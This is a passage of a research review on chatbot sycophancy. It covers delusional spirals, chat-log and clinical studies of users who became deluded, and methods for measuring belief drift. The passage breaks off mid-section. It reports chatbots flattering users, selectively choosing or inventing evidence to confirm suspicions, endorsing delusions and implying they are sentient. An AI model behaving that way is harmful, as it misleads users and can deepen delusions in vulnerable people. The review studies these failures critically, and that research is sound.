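Outside an experiment, people choose their own chatbot, and many seem to prefer one that agrees with them. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, rated the quality of its responses 9% higher and were more willing to use it again.

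This preference may have a limit. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were working on decisions, often for money, and may have wanted information more than sympathy. Naveed and Fain found that people didn't rate openly sycophantic chatbots significantly higher than the ordinary one for respect, trust or satisfaction. Ordinary chatbots may already be about as agreeable as most people want.

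It isn't clear whether the effects on belief would be larger or smaller if people chose for themselves when to use a chatbot. Someone who keeps returning to an agreeable chatbot will hear far more agreement than a participant in a ten-minute experiment. But people who seek out agreement may already be too certain for a chatbot to strengthen their beliefs much. Somewhat reassuringly, Conlon and Schwardmann found that people weren't especially keen to consult a chatbot on the decisions where it polarised them most, and that those who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leaning than others did.

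### How long do the effects last?

The political experiments, the conflict experiments and the number puzzle all measured people's views right after the conversation. A two- or three-point shift on gun control could easily disappear within a week, after the person reads the news or talks to a friend who disagrees. It could also last, especially if the person remembers the one-sided facts but forgets where they came from.

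In the three-week study, the shift in where people would go for advice appeared early and was still there at the end, and people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot. But the conversations continued throughout, so the study doesn't show whether these effects last after people stop. To find out whether agreement has a lasting effect on belief, researchers would have to ask the tenant about the deposit again a month after the last conversation, and compare the answer with that of a tenant who had never discussed it with a chatbot.

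## Do users and models amplify each other's beliefs over long conversations?

Suppose the tenant keeps talking to the chatbot about the deposit for weeks. The tenant calls the landlord a cheat, and the chatbot agrees and adds a reason. The tenant comes back more certain and makes a bigger accusation, which becomes part of the chatbot's context. Hundreds of messages later, the tenant believes that the landlord, the letting agent and the council are working together.

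In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) compare this kind of loop to a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. They argue that the chatbot's tendency to agree strengthens the user's belief, and the stronger belief then shapes the chatbot's next reply. They use a chatbot's "beliefs" only as shorthand for the position it is playing out. Two of them work in British mental health clinics and had seen something similar in patients with emerging psychosis or mania.

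Dohnány and colleagues also simulated the loop with two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one playing a user with some degree of paranoia and the other playing a chatbot. The two spent ten turns discussing a worrying event at work. Across 300 conversations, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. But a model played the user, so the result doesn't show that a person would respond the same way. The chatbot was also told to play one of six characters, some of which encouraged paranoia. Dohnány and colleagues call much of their proposal speculative and say it is unclear how common the loop is.

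An experiment that tried to drive people into delusions would be unethical, and most experiments on agreement lasted only minutes. Researchers have therefore relied on mathematical models and on the chat logs of people who had already become deluded.

### How a rational user could spiral

Even a careful, rational user could fall into such a loop. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues showed this with a simulated user who updates her beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require.

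In each round, the user voices one of two opposing hypotheses, choosing each with a probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and reports on one. If the reply is impartial, the chatbot picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully. If the reply is sycophantic, the chatbot reports whatever best supports the hypothesis the user just voiced, making it up if necessary. The user then updates her belief as if every reply were impartial. Sycophantic replies don't favor a particular hypothesis, because they would support the opposite one just as readily if she voiced it.

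Suppose the tenant thinks there is a 50% chance that the landlord habitually cheats people. In the researchers' settings, a piece of evidence, such as a former tenant's review or a court record, points to cheating 60% of the time if the landlord is a cheat and 40% of the time if he is honest. Each piece of evidence against him therefore multiplies the odds that he is a cheat by 3/2. Five in a row multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which raises the tenant's belief to 88%. Twelve raise it past 99%. Chandra and colleagues call it a "catastrophic delusional spiral" when a user becomes 99% sure of something false.

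Each level of sycophancy was tested in 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds. An impartial chatbot hardly ever caused a spiral. If the landlord is honest, only 40% of the chatbot's reports count against him, and the chance that these ever outnumber the favourable ones by twelve is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. Spirals were significantly more common when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and when every reply was sycophantic, half the users became convinced of the falsehood.

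Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that made up evidence at random. It misled some users too, but fewer than the sycophantic one at every level, because the evidence it made up didn't depend on what the user had just said.

### Truthful chatbots and forewarned users

In the model, preventing the chatbot from making things up reduced spirals but didn't eliminate them, because the chatbot could still choose which true facts to report.

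This follows from the researchers' settings, in which each of two pieces of evidence has a 60% chance of favouring an honest landlord. If the tenant voices a suspicion, a truthful but fully sycophantic chatbot can support it unless both pieces favour the landlord, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). So 64% of its reports will count against him, compared with 40% from an impartial chatbot. If the tenant instead says the landlord seems fine, only 16% of the sycophantic chatbot's reports will count against him (0.4 × 0.4).

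As the tenant becomes more suspicious, they voice the suspicion more often and hear more evidence for it. Once they are about 71% sure, the next report is more likely to strengthen the suspicion than to weaken it. Three bad reports in a row are enough to bring an undecided tenant to that point.

The other remedy is to warn users. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates from its replies how sycophantic it is. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above that range, spirals declined because the flattery became obvious. Oddly, warned users were misled more often by the truthful chatbot than by the one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

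Chandra and colleagues correctly conclude that neither remedy is a complete cure, but warnings work better in this model than that suggests. Someone who starts out undecided and correctly understands how the chatbot might select its reports will become 99% sure of a falsehood at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they consider possible. This limit follows from the rules of probability, under which even a perfect reasoner will sometimes be wrong when 99% sure.

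The bigger problem is that real people may not use a warning so well. Chandra and colleagues describe two men whose delusions made the news. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks came to believe he had made a mathematical discovery. Both eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them, but their delusions kept getting worse.

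### What the model leaves out

The simulated user starts out 50% confident, which is reasonable for a suspicion about a landlord but not for a belief in a false universe. If the tenant began with a one-in-a-thousand belief that the council was involved, reaching 99% would take 29 unanswered reports, and the tenant would at first voice the idea only once in a thousand messages. Chandra and colleagues found that a lower starting belief made spirals rarer but left the differences between chatbots much the same. The model is therefore a better explanation of how a plausible suspicion strengthens than of how someone comes to believe something outlandish. People may reach outlandish beliefs through smaller steps, each plausible given the last, but the model can't represent this because it has only one hypothesis and its opposite.

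It also assumes that every round brings new, independent evidence, but a real chatbot would soon start repeating itself. Hearing about the same bad review five times still gives the tenant only one piece of evidence, so their belief should stop at 60%. People may well treat repetition as confirmation, but then they are no longer ideal reasoners.

The simulated user also doesn't talk to anyone else. A real tenant might ask a friend, or get a letter from the landlord with a receipt for the cleaning. This omission matters less for people who have withdrawn from others and spend most of the day with a chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues expect people vulnerable to mental illness to be at the greatest risk, and note that people with psychiatric diagnoses are more often isolated.

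Batista and Griffiths tested a similar theory on real people with their number puzzle, but only for three rounds. In both theories, the chatbot's replies depend only on what the user has just said, so it has no position of its own that could drift. Chat logs suggest this omission is important.

### Nineteen people who became deluded

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people's conversations with chatbots in *The Dynamics of Delusion*. The researchers found many of them through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel chatbots have harmed them, and others through journalists. GPT-4o wrote most of the replies for ten of the 19, and GPT-5 for one. The researchers didn't know which model the other eight had used.

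*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) reports that around half of the same people's chat logs included pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and around half included discussions of whether AI is sentient. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation. One told a user that their idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became much more likely to return it within three messages, and also to imply that it was sentient.

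To study who was influencing whom, Mehta and colleagues had a language model label every message by whether it endorsed a delusion. A message counted if it appeared to express belief in something impossible or highly implausible, excluding fiction and jokes. The model labeled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

They then estimated four kinds of influence: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each party to its own later messages. In their model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and the effect fades over time. Its size is

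β × e^(−λn)

where β is the starting strength, λ is how fast the influence decays, and n counts the messages that the influenced party has written since, including the current one. The effects of separate messages add up, and the total raises the log-odds that the next message will endorse a delusion. The table gives the estimates of β and λ, and the effects on the next message and the third message that follow from the formula.

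| Influence | Starting strength (β) | Decay per turn (λ) | Effect on next message | Effect on third message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 1.25 | 0.06 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| User on own messages | 1.01 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Chatbot on own messages | 1.25 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.56 |

One turn of decay reduces the figure of 5.68 to 1.25 by the chatbot's next reply. For an average participant, if neither party has said anything delusional so far, a delusional message from the user raises the chance of a delusional reply from about 7% to 21%. In the same situation, a delusional message from the chatbot raises the chance that the user's next message will be delusional from about 5% to 8%.

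The user's influence on the chatbot is stronger at first than the chatbot's influence on the user, but it fades faster. The two are equal after about 2.3 turns (ln(5.68 / 1.25) / (1.51 − 0.86)), so the user has more influence over the next two replies, and the chatbot has more from the third message onwards.

Mehta and colleagues emphasise that the chatbots' influence on users lasted longer than the users' influence on chatbots, but both were very small by the third message. Added up over all later turns, a delusional message from a user had a larger effect on the chatbot (about 1.6) than one from the chatbot had on the user (about 0.9). The chatbots' average influence across the logs was still larger, at 0.38 compared with 0.24, mainly because they wrote more than twice as many delusional messages.

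### Why the chatbots kept themselves going

The largest influence in the logs was from the chatbots' earlier messages on their later ones. It averaged 1.09, compared with 0.39 for users' influence on themselves. For about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, their own earlier messages had raised the odds of another delusional one more than sevenfold. The same was true of 2.8% of users' messages.

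This influence builds up because it takes about 2.5 turns to halve, and a chatbot often writes another delusional message before the effect of the last one has worn off. If every message endorsed a delusion, the combined effect would approach 4.0. The users' influence on themselves fades almost as slowly and could reach 3.0, but less of it accumulated because users endorsed delusions only about half as often. This difference in frequency explains more of the gap than the difference in strength or decay.

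A chatbot rereads its own earlier messages before every reply, and pretraining teaches it to continue a text consistently. One chatbot in the logs told its user, "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence." A sceptical reply after that would contradict the text so far. Making a chatbot less deferential might therefore not be enough to end a spiral already under way. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing both whether chatbots avoid endorsing delusions and whether they can recover after endorsing one.

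### What the logs can't establish

Mehta and colleagues tested whether the influence ran both ways by comparing their full model with one that left out the chatbots' influence on users. The full model fitted the data only slightly better. On average, it gave about 0.8% more probability to the label that each user message actually had. The improvement was statistically significant (χ² = 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom), but with about 181,000 user messages, even a slight improvement is highly significant.

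Better prediction also doesn't prove that the chatbots caused anything. The tenant might read a forum about corrupt councils and bring its theories to the chatbot. If the chatbot repeats a theory and the tenant then develops it, the chatbot's message will predict the tenant's later message even if the forum was responsible for both.

Labelling errors could have the same effect. Compared with the majority view of three human raters, about a third of the user messages that the labelling model flagged as delusional weren't, and it missed about a fifth of those that were. The raters agreed with each other only moderately. If the tenant hints that the council is involved, the labelling model misses the hint, and the chatbot then states the idea outright and the tenant agrees, the data would show the chatbot introducing the tenant's idea.

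The labelling model also read the three preceding messages for context, so it may have been more likely to label an ambiguous "yes, exactly" as delusional if it followed a delusional message. This would create some apparent influence along all four pathways.

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is unusual. They excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, and people whose chatbots talked them out of a strange idea have little reason to join a support group. The logs may show how a spiral continues, but they can't show how often conversations turn into one.

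The results also don't quite show amplification, because the labels record whether a message endorses a delusion, not how firmly the user believes it. The statistical model also treats each conversation separately, so it would miss a user who came back more convinced each day. Half the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, although some users exchanged tens of thousands of messages in total. The results are better evidence that delusional talk sustains itself within a conversation than that beliefs grow stronger over weeks.

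### Would the delusions have happened anyway?

Some psychologists think chatbots mostly provide new content for delusions rather than cause psychosis. In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, Carlbring and Andersson (2025) point out that people with psychosis have long built new technology into their delusions. Patients used to believe that the radio or television was sending them personal messages, but few people would say that television caused their illness. Someone who now believes that a chatbot is sentient might have held an equally strange belief about television in 1960.

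Carlbring and Andersson still think chatbots can do harm, though. Unlike a book or a film, a chatbot can agree with a delusion and invite the user to elaborate on it, which good clinical practice forbids. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, by Hudon and Stip (2025), similarly treats chatbots as something that can shape the onset or form of psychosis in vulnerable people, without claiming that they cause it. The case report *You’re Not Crazy*, by Pierre and colleagues (2025), lists both existing risk factors for psychosis and the chatbot's sycophancy and the user's immersion in it.

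Medical records offer some support for each view. Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients whose psychosis was linked to using a chatbot and another 28 who had delusions about AI but no record of using it, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The second group fits the rival view well, since AI was the subject of their delusions but had apparently never replied to them.

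The researchers also classified the chatbot's role in each case. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a similar classification, in which a chatbot can be a catalyst that brings on new symptoms, an amplifier of existing ones, a "co-author" of a harmful story, or the object of the delusion. At Vanderbilt, the chatbot worsened existing symptoms in 64% of the 28 cases and was the object of the delusion in 21%. It was rarely a catalyst. For 61% of the patients, this was their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of those who had AI-themed delusions without using AI.

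This is probably the best evidence so far that chatbots more often worsen psychosis than start it, but it relies on clinicians' notes and a rating system that nobody has clinically validated. A clinician can see that symptoms got worse while a patient was using a chatbot, but not what would have happened without it. People in the early stages of psychosis might also turn to a chatbot because they are getting worse. As one of the researchers told Psychiatric News, they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them.

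Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, which fits the idea that a sycophantic model was partly responsible. But chatbots were also becoming more popular, and clinicians may have become more likely to ask about them.

A planned study could help establish whether patients' symptoms or chatbots' endorsement of their delusions came first. According to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, researchers at UCSF and Stanford will compare patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records. If the symptoms usually came first, it would be hard to argue that the chatbots had started the delusions, although they could still have made them worse.

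### How common is this in ordinary use?

The 28 Vanderbilt patients were 0.013% of the people who received mental health care there. This percentage doesn't measure the risk of using a chatbot, because the researchers didn't count how many of the other patients used one, and doctors may have missed cases by not asking.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of ordinary conversations. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", which includes distorted beliefs, value judgements that aren't really the user's own, and actions that go against the user's values.

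The researchers distinguished between potential and actual distortion of users' beliefs. They rated a conversation's potential for distortion as severe if Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. They counted distortion as actual if the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief, such as acting on it. They found severe potential in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300) and actual distortion in 0.048% (about one in 2,100).

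Some of these conversations closely resembled the delusional spirals in the 19 people's logs. Users described being followed or watched, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In one group of about 50 cases of actual distortion, people ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or cancelled subscriptions because of what they had come to believe. Most still believed it at the end of the conversation.

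In conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, Claude rarely invented claims outright. It most often validated what the user already thought, and the potential for distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but the researchers were examining conversations that had already gone wrong. Conversations in which a small suspicion stayed small would be less likely to be included, so escalation would look more typical than it is.

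The risk also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, which lowers the overall average. The tenant's dispute is closer to the relationships and lifestyle group, but the 8% includes people who asked Claude to write their messages or make their decisions, not just those at risk of a false belief.

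Small classification errors matter a lot when outcomes are this rare. If the classifier wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two-thirds of the severe cases would be mistakes. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but on their four-level scale, a one-level error can turn "moderate" into "severe". The rate of actual distortion could also be higher than they found, since many people who adopt a false belief never mention it to the chatbot.

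Users' ratings were not a reliable warning sign. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with actual distortion of beliefs got a thumbs-up more often than average. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when they regretted an action they had taken with Claude's help, but those who had adopted a false belief presumably didn't know it was false.

In the same set, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether Claude had changed or its users had. For example, as Claude got better at routine tasks, fewer people may have rated it for failing at them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the set.

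Rates per conversation are also a poor guide to how many people are affected. Suppose everyone has 300 conversations a year, and 0.048% of all conversations distort the user's beliefs. If the risk were the same in every conversation, about 13% of people would have at least one such conversation in a year. If each affected person had thirty of them, only about 0.5% of people would be affected. Long spirals like those in the 19 people's logs would be closer to the second case, but Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately and couldn't tell which ones came from the same person.

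## How can drift in the model and in the user be measured?

To find out whether a long conversation about the deposit changed the chatbot's view, the tenant's, or both, researchers can ask both the same questions before and after it. One question might be how unfair the deduction was, from 0 (perfectly fair) to 100 (outright theft). The researchers then compare each party's later answers with its earlier ones.

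A chatbot's answers to the same question vary even without drift, so one baseline answer isn't enough. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) poses the same question five times in fresh conversations, treats the spread of those answers as noise, and counts only change beyond it as drift. Answers also vary with the question's wording. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) words each question six ways but treats the question as the unit of analysis, so the six versions count as one question.

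### Questioning the model in a copy

Asking the chatbot for a rating halfway through a conversation could change the rest of it, because the chatbot will tend to stay consistent with an earlier answer such as "I'd say 70". To avoid this, researchers can pause after the tenth turn, for example, and copy the conversation. They ask for the rating in the copy and continue the original without the question or answer.

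In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this method on a guessing game. They had a model secretly pick one of ten numbers and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After every turn, they asked the model in a copy of the conversation which number it had picked. GPT-4o's answer changed on about 43% of turns, although its answers in the game never contradicted each other. It may never have settled on a number and just made one up whenever it was asked, and it could do the same with an opinion about a deposit.

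Asking a question in a copy of the conversation keeps it from affecting later turns, but it can still change the state that researchers are trying to measure. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight small and medium-sized models rate their own states, such as happiness or interest, in copies of a conversation. They also estimated those states from the models' internal activity. Asking for a rating shifted the internal measure by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and asking how long the last reply had been also shifted it. The ratings mostly tracked the model's state after the question rather than before it. The study measured moods rather than opinions, but its result is a good reason not to treat a rating as a direct reading of the model's earlier state. Asking the same question in every conversation helps, because any shift common to all of them cancels out when researchers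 compare them.

The form of the question also matters. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes asking a model yes-or-no questions in a copy of the conversation and recording the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". About 83% of these probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so this method could easily miss a gradual change. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) instead used several answer options and rotated them through every position, because a model may favour option A regardless of its content.

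Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also look for drift there, without asking the model questions. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that models departed from their usual persona most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and rarely in ones about coding. But a model's persona can change while its stance on an issue stays the same, so researchers still need to ask about stance.

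### Separating mirroring from other drift

To measure how much of the chatbot's drift follows the user, researchers run matched conversations with users on opposite sides. Both users give the same facts and argue equally hard, but one says the deduction was theft and the other says it was fair.

Suppose the chatbot starts at 50 and ends at 70 with the first user and 40 with the second. Mirroring, the part of the change that follows the user, is half the difference between the final scores, (70 − 40) / 2, or 15 points. Common drift, the part that happens whichever side the user takes, is the average final score minus the starting score, 55 − 50, or 5 points. Together they account for both results, since 50 + 5 + 15 = 70 and 50 + 5 − 15 = 40. Someone who saw only the first conversation might have attributed all 20 points to mirroring. Geng and colleagues' shift score couldn't have separated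 the two parts either, because it measures only how far a model moves from its original position.

One pair of conversations is far too few to measure mirroring reliably. If final scores typically vary by 10 points between identical runs, the estimate from a single pair has a standard error of about 7 points. With 50 pairs, the standard error falls to about 1 point.

Common drift also has more than one possible cause. The chatbot might lean towards tenants in any long conversation, or it might give way more readily to tenants than to landlords. A third conversation, with an undecided user, helps to tell these apart. If the chatbot ends at 55 there too, it probably drifts that way by itself. If it stays at 50, it is more likely to be responding unequally to the two sides. Nogueira and colleagues included an undecided user for a similar reason. The chatbot also needs to start near the middle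 of the scale so that it has room to move either way.

Testing a model with users on only one side of a question can make a fixed preference look like sycophancy. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) found that a small Llama 3 model agreed 90% of the time with a user who thought books were better than films. It disagreed about as often with a user who preferred films, so it apparently favoured books whatever the user thought. On cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee, it agreed with users on both sides.

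Researchers who show a model both sides of a dispute have to decide how closely to match the two versions. Naveed and Fain used 1,591 pairs of stories that told the same conflict from opposing perspectives. GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions cleared both narrators of blame in about 25% of pairs, and a strongly sycophantic version did so in 63%. But two people's accounts of a conflict can differ in more than who is speaking. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter test, which changes only the order of the two positions and which one the user calls "my" view.

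In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) turned the comparison into a score that needs neither a correct answer nor a judge. They added a remark to each question that nudged the model towards an answer or away from it. The score is

log₁₀(rate when nudged towards the answer / rate when nudged away)

with a tiny constant added to both rates to avoid dividing by zero. A model that gives the answer 60% of the time with one nudge and 30% with the other scores 0.30. The ratio behaves badly when a rate is near zero, though. One Mistral model scored 5.97 in one condition, which sounds like a millionfold effect. It is what the formula gives if the model chose the answer about 93% of the time with one nudge and never with the other, and a constant ten times larger would have cut the score to about 5. Half the difference in percentage points doesn't have this problem.

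### Separating justified revision from drift

Good evidence, such as the tenant's signed check-out report, should change the chatbot's position, so drift isn't always a fault. A good study therefore has the user present new evidence in some conversations and merely insist in others.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four small models on questions that had correct answers. When a model was right, they suggested a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" When it was wrong, they gave it a reference note supporting the correct answer. On average, the models abandoned right answers 17% to 74% of the time and corrected wrong ones 54% to 64% of the time, depending on the model. The models made fewer corrections when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion.

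Training the models to resist pressure often made them worse at using evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, the training reduced a Llama model's unjustified changes by 33 percentage points, but it also reduced justified corrections by about 50 points. If researchers had counted only changed answers, the training would have looked successful.

Ma and colleagues tested pressure and evidence on different questions. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) tests each question with pressure, with new information, with both and with neither. When both are present, the model's original answer, the user's answer and the answer the information supports are all different, so the model's final answer shows whether it kept its original answer, deferred to the user or followed the information.

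The matched conversations about the deposit can include the same test. Suppose that giving the chatbot the check-out report raises its final scores from 70 and 40 to 85 and 75. The average rises from 55 to 80, and half the difference between the scores falls from 15 to 5. The report has raised the scores a lot whichever user was asking, and the user's opinion now affects them less, as should happen when a revision is justified.

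It's harder to say how far a piece of evidence should move someone's view. Samanta and colleagues used coin flips because the right answer can be calculated. Someone who starts with no idea how biased a coin is and sees seven heads in ten flips should put the probability of heads on the next flip at (7 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 67%. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. A chatbot can therefore overreact to evidence even when it isn't deferring to anyone.

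Landlord disputes have no such formula, but researchers can still vary who gives an opinion. *BASIL* compares a model's estimates when nobody gives an opinion, when a third party gives one, and when the user gives the same one. Suppose the model puts the tenant's chance of winning at 60%, 65% and 75% in these cases. The first 5-point rise might be a reasonable response to evidence, but the other 10 points come from the opinion being the user's. Samanta and colleagues gave models the facts of Reddit disputes either as text or in a simulated conversation with the person involved. The models favoured that person more in the conversation.

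### What BeliefShift measures

In *BeliefShift*, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) tested whether models can track a user's changing beliefs over many sessions. Annotators and a language model wrote 2,400 histories of 10 to 50 sessions each, about health, politics, personal values and products. Human annotators rated the fictional user's beliefs after each session and noted any new evidence. Seven models, most from 2024, then read the sessions and estimated the user's beliefs.

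The benchmark has four scores. Revision accuracy measures how well a model's estimate follows a change that new evidence caused. Drift resistance is meant to measure whether the estimate stays the same when there is no new evidence. Contradiction handling measures whether the model notices that the user has contradicted an earlier position. Evidence sensitivity is the share of sessions with new evidence in which the estimate moved noticeably, minus the same share for sessions designed to invite drift without evidence. The table gives results for four of the models when they could also read five relevant earlier sessions.

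| Model | Revision accuracy | Drift resistance | Contradiction handling | Evidence sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.81 | +0.42 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.76 | +0.63 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.77 | +0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 | +0.19 |

Myakala and colleagues conclude that models face a trade-off between following justified changes and resisting drift. GPT-4o and Claude fit that description, but across all seven models, the two scores tend to rise together (correlation of about 0.5). Myakala and colleagues also conclude that models respond more to conversational pressure than to evidence, especially in politics. Their results contradict this, because every evidence sensitivity score is positive, even in politics.

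The drift score has a more basic problem. As printed, its formula takes the similarity between the direction the model's estimate moved and the direction the annotators' rating moved, and subtracts it from 1. If the annotators' rating doesn't change, as it shouldn't in these sessions, the model gets a perfect score however much its estimate moves. If the rating changes a little, a model that follows it correctly gets a lower score.

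*BeliefShift* also can't show whether a chatbot changes anyone's mind. The users are fictional and their conversations were complete before the tested models read them, so nothing a model wrote could influence a user. The scores for revision and drift don't measure the model's own stance either. The paper's most useful contribution is its record of when new evidence appeared, which a study of real conversations would also need.

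### Measuring drift in users

Researchers can't question a copy of the user, so every question they ask becomes part of the user's experience. They should ask few questions during the conversation and mix them with unrelated ones, about train fares or pets, for example, so that the user doesn't guess the purpose. They should repeat the questions several weeks later.

A single score for change isn't enough. On a scale from 0 to 100 with 50 as neutral, direction is the second rating minus the first. Extremity is the change in distance from 50:

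|second rating − 50| − |first rating − 50|

Three people show why the difference matters:

| First rating | Second rating | Direction | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 80 | +10 | +10 |
| 30 | 40 | +10 | −10 |
| 70 | 30 | −40 | 0 |

The first two people moved in the same direction, but only one became more extreme. The third moved to the opposite side, but the extremity score didn't show this. Measuring certainty requires a separate question because neither score captures it.

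Measuring how often opinions change can give a different result from measuring how far they move in one direction. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, opinions changed about equally often with every version of the chatbot, but people who used the version that put accuracy first moved further towards disagreeing with the statement under discussion than those who used the ordinary version. Supporters may have become less supportive, opponents more opposed, or both. Average confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, but the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the rise might have happened anyway.

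A study of drift in users needs one comparison group with a neutral chatbot and another with no chatbot. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the group without a chatbot had no task between the first and last surveys, while the others had twelve conversations about personal problems. A further group that wrote about its problems without a reply would have shown how much of any change was due to the writing.

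Comparison groups also correct for regression to the mean. Any rating partly reflects momentary mood, so people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one next time. Suppose the average rating is 50 and the correlation between two ratings, without a chatbot conversation in between, is 0.8. People who first answer 90 will average 50 + 0.8 × 40, or 82, the second time. If a chatbot pushed them up by 3 points, they would average 85 and still seem to have become more moderate. People in the comparison group who also started at 90 would average 82, and the difference between the groups would show the 3-point effect.

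Asking people the same questions twice can also affect their answers. A tenant who has rated the landlord's dishonesty may think about it more, or repeat the rating to seem consistent. To address this, the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed in 1949 that researchers skip the first questions for half of each group. Suppose that, compared with no chatbot, the chatbot raises final ratings by 6 points among people who answered the first questions but by only 4 among those who didn't. Then the first questions made people more responsive to the chatbot, and 4 points is the better estimate of its effect in ordinary use.

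### Estimating influence in both directions

With repeated measurements of both parties, researchers can estimate who influences whom. A simple model for the user is

user's next stance = a + b × user's last stance + c × chatbot's last stance

where c estimates the chatbot's influence on the user. A matching equation for the chatbot estimates the influence in the other direction. Mehta and colleagues' model of delusional conversations is a more elaborate version, in which influence fades over several turns.

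Such a model, applied to chat logs, has the same weaknesses as theirs. Errors in measuring the tenant's stance can look like influence from the chatbot, and so can outside causes, such as a forum the tenant reads.

Randomising the replies solves both problems. At certain turns, the chatbot writes two replies to the same message, and the tenant is shown one at random. One reply agrees and the other stays balanced, but both contain the same facts and are about the same length. The forum and the tenant's existing views can't affect which reply is shown, so with enough people, any systematic difference in what people say next must come from the reply. To measure effects that build up, researchers can give some people agreeing replies at 20% of these turns and others at 80%. For people at risk of delusions, an ethical version of the experiment could make the chatbot less agreeable than usual,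 but not more.

The user's influence on the chatbot is easier to test, because the chatbot can be copied. Researchers give each copy the same conversation, changing only how certain the tenant's last message sounds, and compare the replies.

The two estimates together show whether feedback could make the changes in stance grow without limit. Suppose that each point of change in the tenant's stance moves the chatbot's by 0.3 points, and each point of change in the chatbot's moves the tenant's by 0.2. A 10-point change in the tenant's stance would then move the chatbot's by 3 points, which would move the tenant's by another 0.6. The next round would add only 0.036, so the tenant's total change would be about 10.6 points, little more than the original 10. The total would grow without limit only if the two effects multiplied together were at least 1. Influence in both directions therefore doesn't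 by itself show that a user and a chatbot are driving each other to extremes.

### Can models stand in for users and judges?

Running hundreds of long conversations with people is expensive, so researchers often have a model play the user. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested how realistic these simulations are. They had 391 people in Britain rate their views on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after reading Reddit comments. Six models then simulated each person, using that person's starting view, demographics and personality.

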